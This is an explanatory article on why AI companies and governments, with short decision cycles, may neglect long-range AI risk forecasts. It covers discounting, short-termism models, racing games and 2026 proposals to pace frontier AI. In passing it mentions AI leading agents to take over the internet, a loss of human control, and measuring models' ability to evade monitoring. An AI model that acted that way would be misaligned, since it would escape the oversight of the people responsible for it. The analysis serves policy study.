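# Long-range AI risk forecasts and the short planning horizons of AI companies and governments

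## How far ahead forecasts look and how far ahead decisions are made

Forecasts of the risks from artificial intelligence (AI) estimate the likelihood and timing of large-scale harm from the technology, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a loss of human control over AI systems. Many concern events years or decades away. AI companies, meaning the developers of the most capable AI models, make most of their binding choices around product releases and funding rounds, while governments make theirs around budgets and elections. Some observers think this difference keeps risk analysis from changing decisions. Others put more weight on competition between companies, on the weakness of the forecasts, or on institutions too slow to respond to a danger that is already close.

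An organisation's planning horizon is how far ahead it considers consequences when making decisions. Its decision cycle is the regular interval between its binding choices, such as model releases, budgets or elections. The two can differ, as when a pension fund's trustees meet every quarter but consider what the fund will owe in forty years.

AI risk forecasts look anywhere from months to decades ahead, so only some of them are long-range. Many give a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, because forecasters expect the gravest dangers to come with it or after it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years. Prediction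 markets and models based on computing power pointed to the 2030s. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Most of these dates have moved closer in recent years. Some warnings look no more than a year ahead. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) recalls that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2026 that AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents in taking over the internet within six to twelve months.

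### Decision cycles in 2026

AI companies now release models months or weeks apart. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, about two months apart each time. These dates come from *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. By its count, Anthropic and OpenAI together released 14 flagship models in 265 days, or one every 19 days. Smaller models come out between flagships. Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September and Haiku 5.5 on 7 October (Anthropic, 2026), and Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Work on successive models overlaps, so the gap between two releases is shorter than the time a company spends preparing either of them.

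Companies with publicly traded shares in the United States, which now include Anthropic, must report their results every three months. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2026), proposed in May to let them report every six months instead. Brady, Breheny and colleagues (2026), in *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*, called this potentially the most significant change to periodic reporting since 1970. It was still a proposal on 24 November, when Knowledge at Wharton published *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026), which included the argument that the SEC overstates the benefits and understates the harms.

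Most companies now plan three to five years ahead and gave up ten-year plans long ago, according to Corporate Board Member's *Shareholder Pressure, AI And Economic Volatility Erode Long-Term Planning, Survey Finds*. In its survey of public-company directors, 71% said their boards held dedicated sessions on long-term strategy, but only 19% said their boards ran scenario exercises on five-year assumptions. The directors were describing their own boards, and one of the survey's partners, the Long-Term Stock Exchange, promotes long-term planning.

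The US Congress approves much of federal spending one year at a time. Voters elect the House of Representatives every two years and a president every four. A British parliament can sit for up to five years.

Computing contracts run far longer than any of these cycles. By November 2026 Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), which cites the company's share-sale filing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due within a year and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest, about half the total, falls due between 2031 and 2045. Amodei has said that the company must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in. He has also said that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so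 that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected.

Long contracts for computing also save money. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company attributed this mainly to $5.0 billion of short-term computing, bought at a much higher price than it pays under multi-year contracts, and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

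A company that releases a model every two months can thus sign contracts that bind it for almost two decades, even though it knows its forecasts are poor. Anthropic reached its revenue target for the end of 2026, an annualised $30 billion, eight months early, according to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026). Frequent decisions are therefore weak evidence of a short planning horizon. But these contracts concern the company's own future income, and a company may plan far ahead for that while giving little thought to harm to others.

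An obligation that runs to 2045 can also make a company's next few releases matter more, because it creates pressure to raise revenue now. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, explains that Anthropic must pay much of its computing bill whether or not it uses the capacity, while many customers can cut their spending or leave with little or no notice. The company told investors that it must expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments.

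### Discounting, present bias and the end of a job

Organisations that compare costs at different dates usually discount the later ones. The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a future gain or loss is reduced to give its value today. With a loss L that arrives in t years and a discount rate r, the value today is

L / (1 + r)^t

Companies commonly ask for returns of around 12% a year or more on new investments, while governments tend to discount public projects at lower rates. A loss of $100 billion in 20 years is equivalent to a loss of about $67 billion today if discounted at 2% a year, and about $10 billion at 12%, so an organisation using the higher rate would spend less than a sixth as much to avoid it. If the same loss is two years away, the figures are $96 billion and $80 billion. Discounting can therefore explain why a company neglects a harm it expects in the 2040s, but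 it explains very little of any neglect of a harm expected in 2028.

A decision-maker with present bias marks down everything in the future by an extra fraction, on top of ordinary discounting. Suppose a company discounts at 2% a year but also counts all later costs at 70% of their value. A safeguard costs $80 million now and would prevent a loss of $100 million that is otherwise certain next year. The company values that loss at 0.7 × 100 / 1.02, or about $69 million, and declines. It is then asked to approve the same safeguard for next year, against the same loss the year after. Both sums are now in the future, so the extra markdown applies to both. The cost counts as about $55 million and the loss as about $67 million, so the company agrees. When next year comes, it faces the original choice and declines again.

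Discounting at a constant rate never produces this reversal. A typical sign of the reversal is that managers sincerely plan a precaution but keep putting it off. The usual remedy is a commitment device, which is a rule, contract or independent body that makes a long-term choice hard to abandon. One example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board's directors.

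The people who decide may also have shorter horizons than the organisations they work for. A manager who expects to leave in five years, and who cares only about results before then, gives no weight to a loss in year 20, whatever the discount rate. A minister who looks no further than the next election likewise ignores any loss after it. If the manager does not know when the job will end, the weight given to later losses falls gradually instead of dropping to zero at a fixed date. A one-in-ten chance of leaving each year raises a discount rate of 2% to an effective rate of about 13%. A patient company can therefore act like an impatient one if it lets its managers follow their own interests. Concern for their reputation, and shares that they must hold after leaving, give managers reasons to look further ahead.

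### When a precaution pays

Discounting is one part of a larger calculation. Suppose a company can pay for a precaution today, for example by testing a model for another month or by hiring more security staff. The precaution costs C and lowers the probability of a harm by Δp. If the harm happens, total losses are L, and the company bears a share s of them. The precaution pays for the company when

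C < Δp × s × L / (1 + r)^t

Let Δp be one percentage point, L $100 billion and s 10%. The right-hand side is then $100 million before discounting. If the harm is 20 years away and the company discounts at 12% a year, the value falls to about $10 million. The table shows the effect of changing one term at a time from this case.

| | Years until harm (t) | Discount rate (r) | Company's share (s) | Most the company should pay |
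|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 12% | 10% | $10 million |
| Harm comes sooner | 2 | 12% | 10% | $80 million |
| Lower discount rate | 20 | 2% | 10% | $67 million |
| Company bears the whole loss | 20 | 12% | 100% | $104 million |

All three changes matter a lot for a distant harm. For a harm two years away, cutting the discount rate from 12% to 2% raises the limit only from $80 million to $96 million, while making the company bear the whole loss still raises it tenfold, to almost $800 million. A longer planning horizon therefore achieves less, compared with changing who pays, as the harm gets closer.

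The other 90% of the loss in the starting case is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the decision-maker. Externalities are easy to confuse with short-termism, which means giving up a larger later benefit for a smaller early one, judged by the organisation's own interests. In the starting case, the precaution is worth $10 million to the company and, at the same discount rate, $104 million to the world as a whole. A company that refuses to spend $50 million on it is therefore not being short-termist, although everyone else would have wanted it to pay. If the precaution costs only $5 million, a company that refuses it is acting against its own interests. Using a discount rate as high as 12% may also be short-termist, and economists have tried to measure how far company rates exceed what investors require.

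The share s tends to fall as the harm grows. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so a company worth $500 billion could in principle bear all of a $100 billion loss but at most 5% of a $10 trillion one. Insurance might narrow this gap, because an insurer could charge careless companies higher premiums this year for a loss that may be many years away. But Anthropic has warned investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The formula is of little use for human extinction, because there is no agreed value for L and no one would survive to be compensated.

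The four explanations for why forecasts fail to change decisions differ in which term causes the failure. If short horizons are the cause, the problem is in r and t, along with present bias and the cut-off at the end of a manager's job. More patient owners or longer terms of office should then help.

People who blame competition and externalities focus on Δp and s. When a rival will soon release a similar model anyway, one company's restraint may lower the probability of harm by only 0.1 percentage points instead of 1, which cuts the limit for a harm two years away from $80 million to $8 million. Competition also raises C, and both effects would apply even to a perfectly patient company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic cautions in its filing that delaying or restricting a model for more testing could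 hurt its competitive position and customer relations.

Sceptics of the forecasts doubt that anyone can estimate Δp. A forecaster may put the chance of a catastrophe at 20%, but the formula requires an estimate of how far a particular precaution would lower that figure. Sarma and colleagues give this as one reason why decision-makers have underused forecasts, and they recommend asking how the outlook would change under different policies. Doubt about Δp does not make it zero. If a company thinks a safeguard is equally likely to cut the risk by two percentage points or not at all, the average reduction is one point, the same as in the worked example. The difficulty is more serious when the company has no sound basis for either number.

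The remaining explanation is lead time, the time between deciding on a safeguard and having it in force. If a safeguard takes three years to build and the harm arrives in two, Δp is zero, and the safeguard isn't worth buying even for a patient buyer who is fully liable for the harm. If there is an even chance that the harm comes first, Δp is half what it would otherwise be. Ortutay reported that Anthropic tells investors its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

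Lead time also limits the usefulness of conditional commitments, a popular response to uncertainty. These are promises to take a stated precaution once a stated danger sign appears. They require little until then, so a company can make one without predicting when the danger will arrive. But the commitment works only if the sign appears early enough to leave time for the precaution. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety rules, has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up progress. Rijo reported that by early November 2026 the company was telling investors it might "imminently" meet that threshold.

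## The view that short horizons keep risk analysis out of decisions

Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, gave this problem a well-known name in *Breaking the Tragedy of the Horizon* (2015), a speech on climate change to the insurers of Lloyd's of London. He argued that the worst effects of warming would arrive after the business cycle, the political cycle and the period that central banks must consider. Central banks look two to three years ahead when they set interest rates, and about a decade ahead when they guard against financial crises. Delay also makes the problem more expensive, because warming depends on total greenhouse gas emissions over time. Carney warned that by the time climate change became a defining issue for financial stability, "it may already be too late".

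Carney found an exception in insurers, who were among the keenest supporters of early action although they mostly sell short-term policies. Their yearly losses from weather, adjusted for inflation, had risen from about $10 billion in the 1980s to about $50 billion over the previous decade. They cared because the harm had already reached them, but they also had to pay for it, so their example supports an explanation based on externalities as well as one based on horizons. Carney's definition combines the two: a cost to future generations that the present one has no direct incentive to prevent.

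Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to create modern AI, makes a similar complaint about AI companies. He puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20% once it far exceeds human abilities. He told Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, that for the companies' owners, "what's driving the research is short-term profits". Researchers look no further than the next step because they follow their curiosity and set themselves "little goals", such as getting a computer to recognise objects in images. More patient owners would therefore not necessarily make researchers look further ahead.

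Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, made the best-known complaint from inside a company. Leike had led OpenAI's work on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. As Fortune (2024) reported, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and described a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders over priorities. The Decoder quotes Leike as saying that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes had to fight for computing power, which OpenAI had promised it. The statement is strong evidence that products came first in one insider's experience, but weaker evidence that short planning horizons were the cause, because a company that feared its rivals might set the same priorities.

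The philosophers John and MacAskill make this case about governments in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*. They write that elected officials usually look two to five years ahead, and that official estimates of what a law will cost stop after a few years or at most a decade. They say this is because officials know little about the distant future, they care more about people alive now, and their institutions discourage them from acting even when they do know and care. Elections reward policies with benefits that voters can see quickly and costs that they can't. Governments also struggle to bind their successors, so voters have good reason to distrust a long-term promise and to oppose paying for it.

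John and MacAskill want institutions that represent future generations. They suggest research institutes inside government, impact statements for laws with long-lasting effects, and permanent assemblies of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens to advise on long-term questions. More tentatively, they propose an upper house of parliament that would represent only future people. Its members would receive pensions set decades later according to how their decisions had turned out, which would give them a personal reason to think ahead. John and MacAskill admit that such powerful bodies are fragile. Israel's commissioner for future generations lasted from 2001 to 2006 and Hungary's from 2008 to 2012.

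Proponents of this view argue that future people matter morally as much as present ones, will probably outnumber them enormously, and have no vote. This concern goes beyond short-termism, because a government could plan a century ahead for its present citizens' pensions and still neglect people who are not yet born.

### How rational managers come to act short-sightedly

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein 1989) presents a model in which managers damage their companies by sacrificing future profits, even though investors are fully rational. Stein was responding to the many economists in the 1980s who doubted that the stock market could make companies short-sighted. They reasoned that a share price reflects all the profits investors expect, so a manager who sacrifices future profits will only lower the price.

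Investors in the model cannot see a company's underlying strength, so they estimate it from current profit. Managers can raise this year's profit by borrowing from next year's, for example by cutting customer service, but next year's loss is larger than this year's gain. Investors cannot observe how much a particular manager borrows, but they understand the temptation and correct for the amount they expect.

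Suppose investors expect a manager to bring forward $10 million of profit every year, and will pay two dollars more for the company for each extra dollar of profit. If the manager stops, reported profit will be $10 million lower than investors expect. They will take this as a sign that the business has weakened, and the company's value will fall by $20 million. So the manager keeps doing it, even though it deceives nobody and makes the company poorer. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does what is individually best and both end up worse off. Everyone would be better off if managers reported honest profits and investors trusted them, but managers could then gain by inflating the figures.

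The damage appears in the lowest yearly return, h, that managers will accept on an investment that outsiders cannot see. In Stein's model,

1 + h = [(1 + r) / (1 − π)] × [1 + πα / r]

Here r is the discount rate that investors apply to the company's shares, π is the fraction of their own shares that managers sell at today's price, and α is the weight, between 0 and 1, that investors give to current profit when they forecast later profits. If managers sell nothing, h, the return they demand, equals r, and they make every investment worth making. With r at 10% and α at 0.2, managers who sell 5% of their shares turn down any investment that would return less than 27%, and those who sell 10% turn down any that would return less than 47%.

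Selling shares is only one reason managers may care about today's price. Stein also mentions the threat of a takeover, pay linked to the share price, and the need to raise money by issuing new shares. Each has the same effect as a higher π.

The argument depends on outsiders being unable to see the investment. Managers have little to gain by cancelling a new factory, because outsiders can see it, but outsiders cannot easily tell extra spending on customers from waste. Such cuts are hard to detect in company accounts, which show most clearly the investments that managers are least likely to cut. Share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investments, which the economist Michael Jensen took as a sign that managers have no reason to hold back. Stein replied that if managers accept only exceptionally profitable projects, any project they announce is good news.

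Jensen also argued that investor pressure stops managers from wasting money on projects of their own. Stein accepts that this happens, but doubts that investors can cut wasteful spending without also cutting some useful spending. A theoretical model cannot show how often each effect outweighs the other, so economists have studied surveys and natural experiments. *Corporate Short-Termism*, a 2025 research review by Wiersema, Koo and colleagues, still found only a "fragmented understanding" of the causes.

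Companies can also push one another into shorter projects. *The short-termism trap* (Dow, Han and Sangiorgi, 2024) presents a model in which some investors study companies closely but have limited money and may have to sell early. Companies want these investors because their trading makes the share price a better guide to how well managers are doing, and so a better basis for managers' pay. These investors prefer projects that show results soon, so each company chooses quicker projects to attract them. But there are only so many well-informed investors, and when every company does the same, none attracts more of them than before and all are left with less valuable projects. In the worst case, the loss cancels the whole benefit of an informative share price, and some companies prefer to stay private.

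In Dow and colleagues' model, an owner who cannot see how hard a manager works may sensibly set short-term targets, even if the manager then neglects better projects that take longer. The waste in the model comes instead from companies competing for the same investors.

### A launch has a date and safety research has none

Neither model is about AI, but the reasoning carries over to a company that divides its engineers and computing power between product launches and safety research. Suppose a launch due in March is running late. Its manager asks to borrow ten engineers for two months from a team studying how to detect deception in future models. With their help the product launches on time, and customers, investors and the press notice. When the engineers return, they need time to get back into their research, which finishes three months later than it would have. The research isn't officially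 late, because nobody had announced a date for it.

A manager who protects the research by refusing to lend its engineers to a launch risks looking incompetent, much as Stein's honest manager appears to run a failing business. If outsiders expect launches to arrive on schedule, they may read a delay as a sign of technical trouble, because they cannot easily distinguish a careful company from one whose model doesn't work. When the next launch is only two months away, the same request soon comes again. Each loan can look reasonable by itself, but the engineers may never return to the research for long.

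Profit matters less in this setting than in Stein's model. Stein notes that investors learn little from the current profits of a start-up whose main product does not exist yet, so they give those profits little weight. In the example above, reducing that weight to zero lowers managers' required return from 47% to 22%. A money manager told Stein that analysts of high-technology start-ups joke: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." Anthropic reported an operating profit for the second quarter of 2026.

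Investors who ignore profit may watch sales growth instead. Aghion and Stein (2008), in *Growth versus Margins*, describe a company that can work either on faster sales growth or on higher profit per sale. If investors pay more attention to growth, a manager who cares about the current share price will pursue growth, which gives investors more reason to watch it. An AI company in that position could lose money for years and still face strong pressure to launch its next model on time.

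### Founders who can afford to wait

AI companies fit this view awkwardly, because founders control several of them and the companies make very long bets. As Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it planned to give its founders extra votes to "help insulate them from outside shareholder pressure" (The Information, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*). Under the arrangement in Anthropic's filing, a company run by the seven co-founders gets 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The special share that carries these votes pays nothing. Dario Amodei owns only about 2% of Anthropic, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders*, so the founders' power comes more from votes than from wealth. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon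 Musk*, places Anthropic among companies whose leaders keep control after the company sells shares.

Anthropic also has plenty of money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. A company that cannot be taken over and has no immediate need for cash should have a low π in Stein's formula. This is a serious objection to any account that blames quarterly reports alone.

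Those who blame short horizons can reply that voting control does not pay for computing. The $131 billion is less than a third of what Anthropic must spend under its contracts before the end of 2030, and the rest has to come from customers or new investors. Founders who cannot lose their jobs may still fear a poor launch just before they need to raise money. According to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), the company is likely to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience as it burns billions of dollars. Mowshowitz thinks the need to appeal to investors has already affected the filing, because it plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

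Staff are another source of pressure. Employees who hold shares may want to sell them at a good price, and talented engineers can leave for a company whose models are ahead. At Anthropic, by Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust that elects most of the directors. Staff may also use their influence in favour of caution, as Leike tried to do at OpenAI.

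Leike's complaint also shows that a company can put products first without being listed on a stock market, since OpenAI was private in 2024 and published no quarterly accounts. But if the pressure to do so comes from the fear of losing staff, customers and investors to a rival, competition explains much of the behavior that this view attributes to short horizons.

The long computing contracts are easier to reconcile with the view. In Stein's model, managers protect the investments that outsiders can see, and data centres are easy to see. A company could therefore plan its computing up to 2045 while repeatedly interrupting research that investors cannot observe. For the same reason, managers should be more likely to protect published safety tests than unpublished work.

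### What should happen if the view is right

If distance in time causes the neglect, AI companies should spend more on preventing a harm as its expected date comes closer, even if their share of the loss stays the same. Carney's insurers fit this pattern. Some forecasts have moved from the 2040s towards the late 2020s, so if this view is right, AI companies should have increased their spending on prevention.

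The prediction is useful only if its supporters say in advance what counts as close. With a launch every two months, a harm one year away is still six launches off. Someone who believes that managers look no further than the next launch could therefore explain almost any amount of neglect until the harm occurs.

Longer tenure should also reduce neglect of long-range risks, as should pay that depends on results many years later. The effect may be modest. Dow and colleagues find that making managers wait longer for their shares can ease short-term pressure but cannot remove it while investors remain impatient. They also find that patient investors make no difference until there are enough of them.

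Stein's reasoning also implies that companies will cut safety work that outsiders cannot see most when they are about to raise funds, and restore it once they have cash to spare. If a well-funded company with secure founders still neglects a harm it expects within two years, impatience is unlikely to be the main reason.

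## The view that competition, not short-sightedness, is the obstacle

An AI company can see a danger clearly, expect it within two years and still do little about it, because its rivals would carry on and most of the harm would fall on other people. People who hold this view do not expect more patient owners or longer terms of office to change much.

### Who pays, and when

The legal scholar Mark Roe makes part of this argument about climate change in Project Syndicate's *Is Stock-Market Short-Termism Really Behind Climate Change?* He distinguishes short-termism, which concerns when a company pays, from externalities, which concern who pays. A company that pours unregulated waste into a river expects never to pay the full cost of the damage. The dumping does not reduce its profits in any year, so its managers would do the same even if they planned a century ahead.

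Roe compares companies to car drivers. Most drivers don't want a climate catastrophe, but driving is convenient and one more trip adds almost nothing to the danger. A fuel tax would change what they do, while encouraging them to value the long term would do little or nothing. Roe thinks people blame short-termism partly because the damage from emissions arrives late, and partly because politicians find it safer to criticise the stock market than to raise taxes.

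He also warns that freeing executives from shareholder pressure may give more power to people who take poor care of the environment. The same doubt applies to the extra votes Anthropic gives its founders, which do not make the company bear any more of the harm from a catastrophe.

Unlike a single driver, whose emissions are negligible, any one of the handful of companies building the most capable AI models might cause a disaster. Their executives would also suffer in a global catastrophe, so the harm is not entirely external to them. But the companies still have a reason to think restraint is pointless, since a rival may build the same thing anyway.

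### A game between two companies

Suppose two companies each decide at every model release whether to hold back for safety or to race. The table gives one company's payoff for each combination of choices, and the other company's payoffs are symmetric.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 5 | 1 |

A company does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both companies therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies to AI companies.

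Companies that face each other repeatedly can do better. Suppose each holds back for as long as the other does, and races for ever after any breach. Let δ be the weight a company gives to the next round compared with this one. Holding back for ever is worth 3 / (1 − δ). Racing now brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ / (1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good when

δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

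With a discount factor (δ) of 0.8, holding back is worth 15 and racing is worth 9. At 0.3, holding back is worth about 4.3 and racing about 5.4. Patience therefore makes holding back more attractive, but it doesn't guarantee that companies will do it, because if each expects the other to race, neither gains by holding back alone.

However, the companies need very little patience to keep the agreement. With two months between releases and a discount rate of 12% a year, the discount factor δ is about 0.98. Secret cheating threatens the agreement more than impatience does, as does the possibility that one company soon wins outright and there is no next round.

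If there is a 15% chance before each release that the race ends for good, δ falls to about 0.83, still well above 0.5. But if a company can race secretly for k rounds before its rival reacts, the agreement holds only if δ^k ≥ 0.5. A company that can hide for a year, or six rounds, gives the later rounds a weight of only 0.34 and will cheat. Even without discounting, the weight would be only 0.38, so patience alone could not save the agreement. The agreement would hold if the rival could detect cheating within six months.

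### A race with a lasting prize

Patience can make a company less careful when companies are competing once for a lasting prize. Suppose the winner earns $10 billion a year forever. That income is worth about $83 billion today to an impatient company with a discount rate of 12%, and $500 billion to a patient one with a rate of 2%. If cutting corners raises a company's chance of winning by ten percentage points, it is worth $8.3 billion to the impatient company and $50 billion to the patient one. An expected loss of $20 billion within the next few months would therefore deter the impatient company from cutting corners, but not the patient one.

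Patience makes a race worse when the danger is close and the rewards are long-lasting. If the losses came as late as the profits, a lower discount rate would increase the present value of both.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this kind of contest. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The term e, for enmity, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival.

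Suppose two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ. This is worthwhile for the follower if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, its payoff from letting the leader win, where e is the enmity between the teams. That is true when s is greater than Δ / e, so the leader can't choose a higher safety level than this without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If e is 0.4, the chance falls to 50%. If e is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

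Armstrong and colleagues found that additional teams and greater enmity can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that does not know how it compares with its rivals cannot tell whether a shortcut would help it win, so it has less reason to take one. Companies that want to keep an agreement need to see whether their rivals are complying, but learning how close those rivals are may make them race harder.

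The model contains no discount rate, and the teams accept high risks even though a disaster would leave them all with nothing. Making a company pay for the harm it causes would therefore not be enough in a race like this, although it could solve Roe's river problem. The teams would also need a way to restrain one another, or less reason to mind losing the race. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, draws on the model's result about enmity to argue that joint safety research could make companies less hostile and give each a stake in the others' caution.

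### What the companies said in 2026

In June Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It added that pausing alone would only change which company was in front, as Felstead (2026) recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

The following month, employees of several companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling its pace. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. An early version listed 1,171 signatories, and the programmer Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324.

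The signatories did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option to pause, not a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement is good evidence that people inside the companies believe competition is the obstacle, but weaker evidence that they are right, because signatories risk little by blaming rivals.

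In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He warned of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives. He committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, but he wanted companies in democratic countries to agree to limit the pace of progress. Democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

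China is the hardest case for any such plan, because an agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones. Amodei responds that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, as reported in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). In terms of the racing model, he thinks the American lead is large enough to give up some of it for safety.

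*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) also describes competition working in favour of safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in that practice. He calls this a race to the top and thinks it works best when the responsible company is ahead. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic's progress therefore also makes it harder for other companies to slow down.

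On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They argued that without such limits cautious companies would fall behind, and said that OpenAI's own pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* they also credit competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power, so they want to restrain it without ending it. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

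### How to measure a limit

OpenAI suggests using perplexity as the measure. It comes from pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. For each prediction, the model assigns a probability p to the word, or part of a word, that actually comes next. The pretraining loss is the average of −ln p, and perplexity is e raised to the power of that loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Lower perplexity usually means a more capable model.

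Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but thought loss alone was a poor basis for a limit. Pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves through rewards for good answers. In Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models, reported in 凤凰网科技's Chinese news article *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, because GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, even though it scored only 137 against o3's 149.

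Kaplan also warned that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. In the two-company game, this would let a company race while appearing to hold back. A limit on pretraining could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behavior. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the time gained to find better training methods. Kaplan would also track models' capabilities after all training, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Those measures would be harder to cheat, but companies would have to reveal more about their most valuable work.

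### The antitrust obstacle

Even companies that wanted to slow down together might break the law by agreeing to do so. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output, regardless of the reasons for them. A joint pause is an agreement to stop developing and selling products, so a court might treat it the same way.

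Courts may not accept safety as a defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damage it caused, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government does not.

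Felstead explains that the legal risk of a pause depends on how companies arrange it. A company that decides on its own to pause faces little risk because it has made no agreement. A formal pact carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor, who would test models and order pauses, fall in between. Promises, inspections and penalties make a pause more credible to rivals, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove an illegal agreement.

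Pachocki's version of the OpenAI plan, in which companies individually adopt common limits, is probably safer legally, but a company could abandon its limit more easily. Felstead would prefer a law requiring companies to stop at stated thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. He thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon, and he opposes any general exemption for AI companies.

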